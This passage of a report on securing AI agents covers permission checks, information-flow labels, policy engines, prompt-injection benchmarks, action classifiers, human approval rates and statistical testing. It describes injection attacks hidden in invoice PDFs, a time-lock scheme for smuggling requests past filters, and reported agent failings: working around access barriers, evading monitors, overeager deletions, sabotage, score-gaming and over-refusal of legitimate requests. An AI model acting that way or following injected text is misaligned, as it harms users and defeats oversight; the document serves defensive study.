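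permit(cancel, u, r) only if owner(r) = u

If u is the agent's user and r is the stranger's place, the check fails and the stranger keeps the place. The result is the same whether the agent wanted to remove somebody or was only testing if it could. The gym is the best party to run this check, because it knows who holds each reservation and can protect its customers from every agent.

A correct rule can lose detail before it reaches the software that enforces it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one recipient. If the system turns this into a credential that means only "may send mail", the mail service can validate the credential correctly and still deliver any message to anyone. Limits can also fail when several agents share a task. Two agents that may each buy one item can together buy two, although the user wanted one. A single agent can also buy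 twice if a request times out and it repeats the request without knowing that the first attempt went through. Ordinary software handles this by giving each operation an identifier that stays the same across attempts. But an agent may react to a timeout by splitting the request or switching to another tool, and then the identifiers no longer match.

The first version of the passport evaluates each call on its own, so a series of small transfers can add up to more than any single call could move. If a clerk had the agent enter a €9,000 invoice as two proposals of €4,500, both would pass. Uchibeke plans to add running totals.

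The evidence for the passport comes from a public contest run by the company Uchibeke founded to develop it. Participants tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under the strictest one. But the strictest policy granted no capabilities and set a limit of $0, so the agent could not have paid anyone. The contest is decent evidence that people can't argue their way past the check, but it provides little evidence on whether a policy can separate good transfers from bad ones.

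### Where a value came from

In the case of the packaging supplier's doctored PDF, rules on actions alone would allow the accounts agent to propose the €4,180 payment, because it is permitted to propose payments and the amount is below its ceiling. But the account number came from the PDF, not from the company's records. Information-flow control tracks that origin so that a rule can check it.

Every value gets an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as public, internal or secret. A value computed from two others takes the lower integrity and the higher confidentiality of the two, so the sum of a trusted and an untrusted number is untrusted. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for letting an action through. The values that steer it, such as the payee or the recipient, must come from trusted sources, and the data it carries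 must not be more confidential than the recipient's clearance allows. That data may be untrusted, since a summary of an email has to contain some of the email.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines such tracking with a separation between two models. The accounts agent would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the company's instructions and the descriptions of the tools, but no invoice. It writes a short program: extract the supplier's name, order number and total from the invoice, look up the order and the account on file, compare, and propose a payment.
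2. An interpreter runs the program. For the extraction it calls another model, which reads the PDF but has no tools, and treats whatever comes back as data.
3. The interpreter labels the values. The total from the PDF is untrusted, while the account number from the supplier database is trusted.
4. At the payment call, the interpreter checks the labels against the policy.

The white text in the PDF contains instructions to pay a new account and to reply by email with a list of all open invoices. The request for the list reaches only the model without tools, and the program has no step that sends such a list. Even if it had one, the rules would block the email because the list would be labelled "internal" and the supplier would lack the clearance. The new account number might appear in one of the extracted fields, but it would be untrusted, so the payment call would fail.

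The amount is harder to handle because it has to come from the invoice, which is the supplier's claim. A strict rule against untrusted values would therefore block every payment. The policy needs an exception, such as letting the invoice total determine the payment if it equals the order total. Specialists call this endorsement. Its counterpart for confidentiality is declassification, which would let the agent quote a supplier its own contract price. Much of the security then depends on these exceptions, because a careless one allows the unsafe data flows that the labels were meant to block.

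Microsoft's FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa and colleagues, 2025), keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses its next step after seeing the last result, so it suits tasks in which the next step depends on what a document contains. According to Zhou and Zhang, it tracks both kinds of label throughout the loop, with trusted code around each tool that assigns labels or passes them on. Labels can spread too far, because once a planning model has read untrusted text, everything it outputs afterwards may count as untrusted. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that fetches a paper and then can't append a summary to a local file, even though the user asked it to. FIDES limits the spread through selective inspection, which lets the planner pass a result along without reading it and open it only if the task requires it.

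Scripts that the model writes can be checked in a similar way before they run. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a compiler examines the whole script, including which tools it may call and where its data may flow. If any step is forbidden, none of the script runs, so a rejected script can't leave a record half changed.

### What the labels cost

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, measures how agents cope with prompt injection. It simulates an office workspace, Slack, a travel service and a bank, and sets 97 tasks. In 629 test cases, an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads. Hempel and colleagues ran CaMeL on it with three different models:

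| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with CaMeL | Tasks completed when nobody attacked, without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 0.2% | 82.7% → 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% → 0.4% | 87.0% → 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% → 0.0% | 29.8% → 26.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the two stronger models completed fewer than half as many tasks with it as without it. The security figures are credible because they come from researchers promoting a competing system, who had little reason to overstate CaMeL's security. The loss of utility is less certain, because each configuration ran only once and nobody was available to approve actions that CaMeL had blocked. Some of those tasks would have gone through if someone had been. CaMeL also uses more computing than an ordinary agent, with about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output by its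 developers' count.

A plan fixed in advance suits routine jobs better than open-ended ones. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their comparison on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, because CaMeL settles its program before the task begins. Such a plan suits invoices fairly well, as most of them go through the same steps. But if a supplier sent a letter explaining that half the pallets will follow in March under a separate invoice, the agent would have to pass it to a person.

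### What has already happened

The right action sometimes depends on something the agent learns while working. If a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week, a list of permitted recipients written beforehand can't include that person. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, present a policy engine for such tasks, developed mainly at Google. A language model reads only the user's request and the tool documentation, then writes a policy for that task. The policy is a regular expression, a compact notation for the permitted sequences of tool calls, with conditions on each call's arguments.

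For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the list of invoices. It may then pay only Acme, and only an amount that appears in the list. Sapien turns this policy into an automaton, similar to Schneider's two-state monitor but more elaborate. The automaton tracks the calls so far and refuses any call that can't continue a permitted sequence. The refusal includes the condition that failed, so the agent can correct itself.

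Two additions handle tasks and conditions that depend on what a text says. First, if the user asks the agent to do the tasks on a to-do list at a web address, the policy initially permits only fetching the page and leaves a gap, which the policy-writing model fills once the agent has fetched the list. Second, if a condition depends on meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, another model is given only those two texts and answers yes or no. An attacker may fool that model, but the fixed conditions still apply, so the email can go only to the address in the policy.

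To test the policies severely, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and that every yes-or-no check gave the attacker's preferred answer. They then looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They paired AgentDojo's tasks and attacks more broadly than the benchmark does, which gave 949 cases. Sapien's policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of these, depending on the model, compared with 82.7% to 86.8% for a simple list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with over 600 tools, the attacks used the tools that the task itself required. Sapien's policies ruled out 64.6% of the 212 attacks, and the list ruled out 32.4%.

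Agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The slowdown was larger, with an average Toolathlon task taking 679 seconds instead of 548, mostly because writing a policy is slow.

Of the attacks that Sapien failed to prevent, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of the text. In one Toolathlon task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a summary file, and the attacker wants it to change a candidate's rejection to a "strong hire". The malicious call uses the same tool on the same file at the same point in the sequence as the legitimate one, and differs only in the words written. The indistinguishability argument therefore applies to tool calls too. More detailed rules have removed most of the pairs of legitimate and malicious calls that look the same, and the pairs that remain differ in content.

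These percentages are a worst case, because a real checking model would catch some of the altered summaries. On AgentDojo, a single goal that only requires the agent to output a certain sentence accounts for 36% of the successful attacks, and no rule on tool calls could have blocked them. Toolathlon has no attacks of its own, so the 84% also reflects which goals Tiffany and colleagues thought of. Still, the shares are nearly the same on two quite different benchmarks.

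The other failures were more ordinary. Some policies let the agent read any web page, so an attacker who wanted it to visit a particular address could succeed. Others named the right folder for a file but not the right file.

Such rules cannot be applied directly to agents that operate a web browser, because their actions are clicks and keystrokes, and a click at a certain point on the screen might open an email or delete it. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *CELLMATE* that forbidding an agent to navigate to a site did not keep it from getting there, since the agent searched for the site and clicked on the result. Their system, ceLLMate, instead checks the requests that the browser sends to the website's server. The website publishes a list that matches each kind of request to an action, such as placing an order, and policies refer to these actions. ceLLMate can also count actions,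 since a rule that allows checkout of any cart under $50 would otherwise allow two carts at $49 each.

The protection is only as good as the website's list. If the list omits an action, ceLLMate protects that action no better than it is protected today. Meng and colleagues argue that developers have good reason to keep such lists, as they already do for other security settings. That may be true of Amazon, but a gym whose booking software never checked who owned a reservation probably wouldn't keep a careful list.

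### Holding an action back

All of these checks have to allow or block an action immediately, often before the evidence needed to judge it is available. Suppose a coding agent is following an online guide to set up a project, and one step is to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so blocking the hook would disrupt normal work, but allowing it might install code that steals a password next week.

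Kairos, the system of Hempel and colleagues, can defer an action as well as release or refuse it. It puts the new hook in a copy of the files that only the agent can see, and the agent carries on. When the agent saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send a private key to a stranger, and the policy blocks it. Because of that attempt, Kairos discards the hook, which never reached the real files. This is a practical version of Ligatti and colleagues' edit automata, with the same limit. Kairos can hold back a request that needs only an acknowledgement by giving the agent a stand-in reply, but if the agent needs the real answer, Kairos must decide before the request goes out.

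The monitor runs outside the microVM that contains the agent. A tool call, a typed command and a script all reach it as the same file and network operations, which closes a gap in systems that check only declared tool calls. Hempel and colleagues derive three guarantees that hold whatever the agent does:

1. Every effect that leaves the microVM passes through the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
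3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

The guarantees assume that no other channel exists, that the host and the monitor work correctly, and that the model's provider does not collude with the attacker. Because of the last assumption, the prototype logs traffic to the provider but always releases it. In the theft of files through Claude Cowork, the attacker used an Anthropic account without any collusion by Anthropic, so Kairos, as described, would have released the upload.

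Hempel and colleagues offer no guarantee about which effects the monitor releases. The monitor first refuses anything that an explicit rule forbids. It then releases an effect if the values that control it come from trusted sources and the recipient is allowed to receive the data. It defers everything else to what they call an oracle, either a person or a separate language model, which sees the history and the user's task. The oracle can release these deferred effects but can't overturn a refusal.

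With GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, Kairos cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of its tasks when nobody attacked, about as many as without any defence. When Hempel and colleagues had the monitor refuse everything doubtful instead of consulting the oracle, the attack success rate hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. In this test, therefore, the labels provided the security, and the oracle model's judgement let the agent complete more tasks. In a harder test with a weaker agent, an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, and 8.8% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document.

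These are the developers' own results. AgentDojo's tools are simulated in memory, so the attack rates test the policy and the oracle but not the microVM. The labels also have a known weakness, because the monitor can't look inside the agent and recognises a value by matching its text. If an agent scrambled a password before sending it, the monitor couldn't tell where the password came from, and only the three guarantees would still hold.

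### "An authorization problem, not an alignment problem"

Uchibeke uses these words for the gap between what agents can do and what they should do. The claim fits the gym case, where an ownership check would have protected the stranger from any agent, however badly trained. The claim also has practical support, because a company can change a rule in an afternoon but usually can't retrain the model it rents.

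Uchibeke's own paper makes the second half of the claim hard to accept. It lists alignment as one of the four layers that a working system needs, and says that the passport does not protect against attacks on content or permitted actions with unintended side effects. In the contest, the model itself declined to request a transfer in about a quarter of the attempts under the permissive policy, before any rule applied.

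Tiffany and colleagues note that information-flow systems approve any action that untrusted data has not influenced, so they don't stop an agent that goes wrong by itself. For example, the accounts agent might copy a number from an old order to get a rejected invoice through. The number is labelled "trusted" because it comes from the company's own database, and the payment would go to the correct account. A rule that each order can be paid only once would stop the payment, but the company will probably add that rule only after the first duplicate. Until then, whether the agent makes such a payment depends on what it tends to do when it is stuck.

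A gateway can enforce only the authority that somebody has written into a rule, so the claim is useful only to the extent that people can write those rules. A defender of the claim could still call a second payment on an old order an authorisation failure, because the company never authorised it. But in that sense every harmful action is unauthorised, because nobody wanted it.

### Who writes the policy

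*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how much of what people tell agents could be turned into rules. The study took 64 popular software projects that contain instruction files for coding agents and split the files into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 (64%) were instructions that required, forbade or set conditions on an action, and the rest were descriptions. Most of the instructions concerned something a computer can observe, such as a command or the contents of a file, but 73.6% of those observable instructions depended on context that nobody could fix in advance. For example, a monitor cannot enforce "Run the full test suite before committing" until someone establishes which command runs the project's tests. "Do not update dependencies without approval" depends on what the user has approved at the time.

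That comes to about 830 instructions, or 39% of all the statements in the files. Language models did most of the sorting, and people checked a sample of 100. Software projects may also be unrepresentative, though an instruction from other kinds of work, such as "pay the invoices that are in order", looks no easier to turn into a rule.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent should write the detailed rules, because it has already read the project. Their system, ActPlane, enforces the rules in the operating system's kernel, so they also apply to commands hidden inside scripts. For example, a rule might block code commits until the tests have passed. An agent under an attacker's influence could write itself useless rules, so ActPlane doesn't let it weaken any rule that was in place before it started. Those earlier rules have to stop a hostile agent, because the rules an agent writes for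 itself help only if it is honest but forgetful.

In ceLLMate, the website's developers or another trusted party write a library of policies, a language model selects the ones that fit the user's request, and the user confirms them. Choosing policies from a library is easier than writing them from scratch, and Meng and colleagues report a selection accuracy above 94%. In Sapien, a language model writes the policies from scratch and sometimes gets details wrong. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had it as "London Luxury", so the agent couldn't book the room. Another misnamed a parameter and left the real one unrestricted.

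The accounts department is better off than most users of such systems because its agent does one job, so someone can write the rules once and correct them over time. That person also has to consider which plan the rules assume. Zhou and Zhang point out that permissions can fit a plan exactly and still be too broad for the task. If the agent sends scanned invoices to an outside service to extract the text, it needs permission to disclose them. It doesn't need that permission if it can extract the text on the company's own server, but trimming the first plan's permissions would never reveal that alternative.

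Even a flawless rule captures only what somebody expressed. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a specification from a security company, ties each permission to one exact final action, so an approval lapses if the amount changes afterwards. The specification states that this does not establish whether the recorded intent was what the person meant. Sapien likewise takes the user's request as given, so if a user names the wrong file for deletion, the policy allows the deletion.

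When a request is vague, the system has to choose how much to permit. If a user asks an agent to "reply to Bob" and the inbox holds messages from two Bobs, one of them an attacker, Sapien permits a reply to either. ceLLMate refuses any request that doesn't name the website, which is safer but more annoying for the user. A company can avoid some of these problems by settling unclear cases in advance. For example, the accounts department might decide to pay for a half-delivered pallet only according to the number of units the warehouse has counted. The gateway can enforce that rule, but someone in the department first has to decide whether the rule is worth an argument with the supplier.

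## Training, classifiers and human approval

A person or a model has to judge the cases that no rule covers, such as whether an email to a supplier concedes too much. In the accounts department, the judge could be the agent's own model, another model that checks the agent's actions, or the clerk. All three make mistakes, and developers have begun to publish how often.

### What training changes

A language model computes its output using billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. Developers shape a model's behaviour by training it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training reinforces whatever led to a high score.

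Examples and grades need a written standard, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on OpenAI's flagship model, OpenAI trained Astra on a large and varied set of examples of how the Spec's principles apply in real situations. It also taught Astra what common sense looks like for an agent, and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during other tasks. To make Astra more resistant to prompt injection, OpenAI had it practise on malicious instructions generated by an automated attacker.

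If graders have marked down workarounds in thousands of tasks, the accounts agent is less likely to copy an old order number onto a rejected proposal, even in a payment system it has never encountered, but it might still do so.

OpenAI measured the effect in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and compared the results with those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous and the records easy to confuse, but every task had a safe way to finish it.

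| Share of runs with a harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any kind, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, no confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with confirmation policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The confirmation policy is a set of instructions that tell the agent when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. It cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four fifths without any retraining, which is useful for a company that rents its model. It helped less with Astra, and did not reduce Astra's data leaks (4.3% without it, 4.5% with it). The difference between the two models doesn't come from training on norms alone, because OpenAI also changed Astra's pretraining data.

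In another test, the agent met a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. When a reviewing model had explicitly refused an action, Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have learned the answers in training. The accounts agent's missing order number is more like the error message than the explicit refusal, so Astra's 19% is the more relevant rate, and it is high for office work.

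Astra behaves better than Sol but is harder to monitor. It is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment, which has improved, as the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring as an extra layer.

In its system card, Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on an automated behavioural audit, ahead of Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single root cause for the attacks on real companies, but it did find that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models, which it tentatively attributes to newer training environments. Training can also make a model too cautious. Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but Anthropic says it also refuses legitimate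 ones more often.

Serious failures remain. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents.

### Ten failings, trained away one at a time

System cards compare whole models, which makes it hard to tell what any one piece of training did. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) isolates the effect better. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, working on ten failings, including deception, power seeking and obedience to injected instructions, mostly in small open models.

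For each failing, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to the model for about 30 minutes, and sent the result to a separate evaluator, which returned a score on several benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents maximised the geometric mean of the shares closed across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method couldn't score well by improving only some of them.

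According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failing. For all ten failings, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had not been shown. For prompt injection, the agents optimised on plain-text attacks, and the model also got better at resisting attacks while using tools. The improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised only a single benchmark.

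In Anthropic's full study, scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. The methods still passed the capability check because it could only detect drops of roughly 11 to 13 points or more, and Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. An accounts agent that resists instructions hidden in white text but more often forgets to include the due date is not clearly better.

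Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, and its best set, of about 2,400 examples, brought that version to 65% on a simulated audit. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The 65% probably overstates how well the method works, since Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit. The researchers also did not test whether any of the gains persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which matters to a company whose vendor updates the model every few months.

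A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

### Classifiers for content and for actions

A classifier is a model that assigns a label or score to its input. Content classifiers evaluate text, which can be a user's request before it reaches the agent's model, a document the agent reads, or something the agent writes. Action classifiers evaluate a tool call before the harness carries it out.

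Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's permission, has one of each. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the content classifier scans files, web pages and other tool results before they enter the prompt. If text looks like an injection, the classifier lets it through with a warning for the model.

The action classifier can block an agent's actions. It doesn't check routine actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, but it checks all others in up to two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the classifier reviews the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

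This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier, and the results because they may contain an attacker's text. The classifier therefore can't determine where a value came from, which information-flow labels do record. In the accounts department, the classifier would receive the company's instructions and a proposal to pay €4,180 to a certain account, but nothing to show whether the account number came from the database or from white text in a PDF.

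Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to catch overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code project, and it set about deleting branches on the shared server. The classifier's error rates were:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data thefts missed |
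|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In May 2026, Anthropic expressed the same result as a catch rate of about 83% for overeager actions. The share of blocks that are justified depends on how common such actions are. If 100 of an agent's 100,000 actions are overeager, the classifier would stop 83 and miss 17. It would also block 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400. Only about one block in six would then be justified, despite the low false-alarm rate.

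With the quick stage alone, the classifier would let through about seven overeager actions and block nearly 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the slower check avoids about 8,100 interruptions but lets through ten more overeager actions. That is clearly a good trade if the ten actions are edits to a draft, but it might not be if they are payments.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A person might make the same mistake, because the user's words are ambiguous.

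Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifiers work, because the models' training had already made them resist nearly all such attempts. Without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded against the same models.

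### One attempt and a hundred

An attacker who fails can send another invoice. At the Gray Swan rate of 0.1% per attempt for Claude Opus 4.7, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5%

Anthropic reports 5% to 6%. This is surprising at first, because the attacker adapted its attempts after each failure, which should push the figure above 9.5%.

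Rounding may explain the gap, because a true rate of 0.06% per attempt would give 5.8%. The other likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose the attacker's methods never work in 92% of scenarios and have a 1.25% chance of success per attempt in the other 8%. The average is still 0.1% per attempt, but the chance of a success within 100 attempts is only 5.7%, because most attempts are made in scenarios where they cannot succeed.

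Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, show this more clearly. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, below the near-certainty expected if the attempts were independent. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

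The average matters less to the accounts department than whether its own set-up is one of the vulnerable ones. If it is, the 1.25% success rate in the example gives an attacker a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 invoices.

### A proof about filters

Better classifiers will lower these rates, but there is a proven limit to what they can guarantee. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, there are harmful prompts that no fast filter can distinguish from innocent ones.

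The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. Their example is to compute r^(2^t) mod n, where n is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else is believed to need t squarings, one after another, and more computers don't help. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key. Puzzle and request together look like random bits.
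2. A program that generates ordinary prompts makes random choices as it writes. The attacker feeds it these bits in place of the random choices, and gets an ordinary-looking prompt.
3. The target model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter that doesn't have enough compute to perform t squarings can't read the request or detect that the prompt contains one. Unlike the pairs of runs that look identical in a sandbox, these prompts differ from harmless ones, but finding the difference takes more computation than the filter can do.

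The result depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which most cryptographers expect but nobody has proved. The filter must be much faster than the model and have no access to the model's weights when it runs. It must also accept innocent prompts, and these must be varied enough to hide a request in. The most important assumption is that the target is a model specially constructed to decode hidden requests. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks.

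They also prove a result about output filters that holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. The result relies on a specially constructed standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. The theorem supports this if "safe" means guaranteed for every possible model. It doesn't show that filters are useless on the models people actually use, and no theorem of this kind could refute the 83% figure. But a vendor can't promise that its fast filter will work on a model it knows nothing about. A rule that allows payments only to the account on file would still stop the thief, because it doesn't depend on interpreting the prompt.

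### People who approve nearly everything

Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, by Anthropic's count in May 2026, and 97% by August.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. Testing whether people catch dangerous requests requires knowing which ones are dangerous. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command while each tester did coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

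The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

By Anthropic's figures, human review added almost nothing to the classifier, at least with reviewers in this state of mind. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so 110 would have got past both.

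The study's results favour a product that Anthropic was about to make the default, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. Developers with a live customer database might take more care, but many don't seem to, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose their mode and may base that choice on the task.

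When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of these rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. Experienced users approve individual steps automatically about twice as often as beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

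The clerk in the accounts department receives up to 20 proposals a day, or 5,000 a year. If five of them are fraudulent, he sees about 1,000 good ones for every bad one, which makes the bad ones very hard to notice. The company could have software release small payments that match the order, the account on file and the warehouse's count, and send him only the rest. He would need to see the account on file, taken directly from the database, next to the proposed one, because the agent's summary may repeat claims from the white text. Some bad payments under the threshold would then go out with no human check, but a clerk who catches one in 20 would have stopped few of them anyway.

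The company could measure how many false proposals the approver catches by adding a few to the queue each month and counting how many he sends back. The payment system would cancel any he approved.

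## What testing can show about an agent's behaviour

The company can test its agent much as it would test its clerk. It replays the 500 old invoices, including the 25 that staff altered, and counts the agent's bad proposals. If there are none, arithmetic can partly determine how strongly that result supports letting the agent work with real payments.

### No failures in n trials

Let p be the probability that the agent fails on one trial, and assume for now that the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

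1. (1 − p)^n = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying agents, traces such bounds to Clopper and Pearson (1934) and Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If a vendor's agents take a million actions a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out that many failures. The vendor would need three million clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

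The company's 500 clean trials give an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of bad proposals, or 30 among the 5,000 proposals that the agent makes in a year. Only the 25 altered invoices give much evidence about attacks, and the exact formula gives a bound of 11% for them. An agent that falls for one altered invoice in nine would still pass that part of the test about one time in 20.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries to estimate how many failures will occur in use. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a failure, so the paper repeats it with three definitions, the narrowest covering only harmful outputs. The accounts department would have to decide whether a wrong due date counts as a failure.

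Small tests miss rare failures even if the test cases are exactly like the real ones, because deployment involves so many more cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes forecasting failures at deployment scale from a much smaller number of queries. This could save a great deal of testing, but the forecast is only useful if the pattern in the sample continues at the larger, untested scale.

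Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued that testing can't feasibly establish failure rates this low for software.

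Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They pointed out that if a long period without failures is the only evidence, the chance of another equally long one is only about even. In a simple version of their argument, the company starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m are also clean is

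(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With n = 500, the chance that another 500 invoices are all clean is 50%, and the chance that all 5,000 invoices in a year are clean is 9%. A company can be more optimistic if it has good reasons besides the test to expect a low failure rate.

Published results of zero failures are often harder to interpret than this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks that it had scored over 30 attempts each. Neither the number of runs nor the number of tasks can simply be used as n. A 0% reported without a denominator may not mean zero failures, because the developer may have rounded it.

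A test in which no attack succeeds can still be uninformative. Claude Code's auto mode let through none of 720 prompt injections, which gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on their success rate. But the success rate measured without auto mode was only 0.09%, so there was roughly an even chance that all 720 would fail even if auto mode did nothing.

### When the trials aren't like the job

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they are drawn from the same kind of work the agent will do, and that the agent stays the same. Testers of AI agents can seldom rely on any of these assumptions.

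Suppose the company gets its 3,000 trials by replaying 30 invoices 100 times each. If the agent's success depends mainly on the invoice, the company effectively has 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%. The extra replays show whether the agent handles those 30 invoices consistently, but not how it would handle an invoice from a new supplier.

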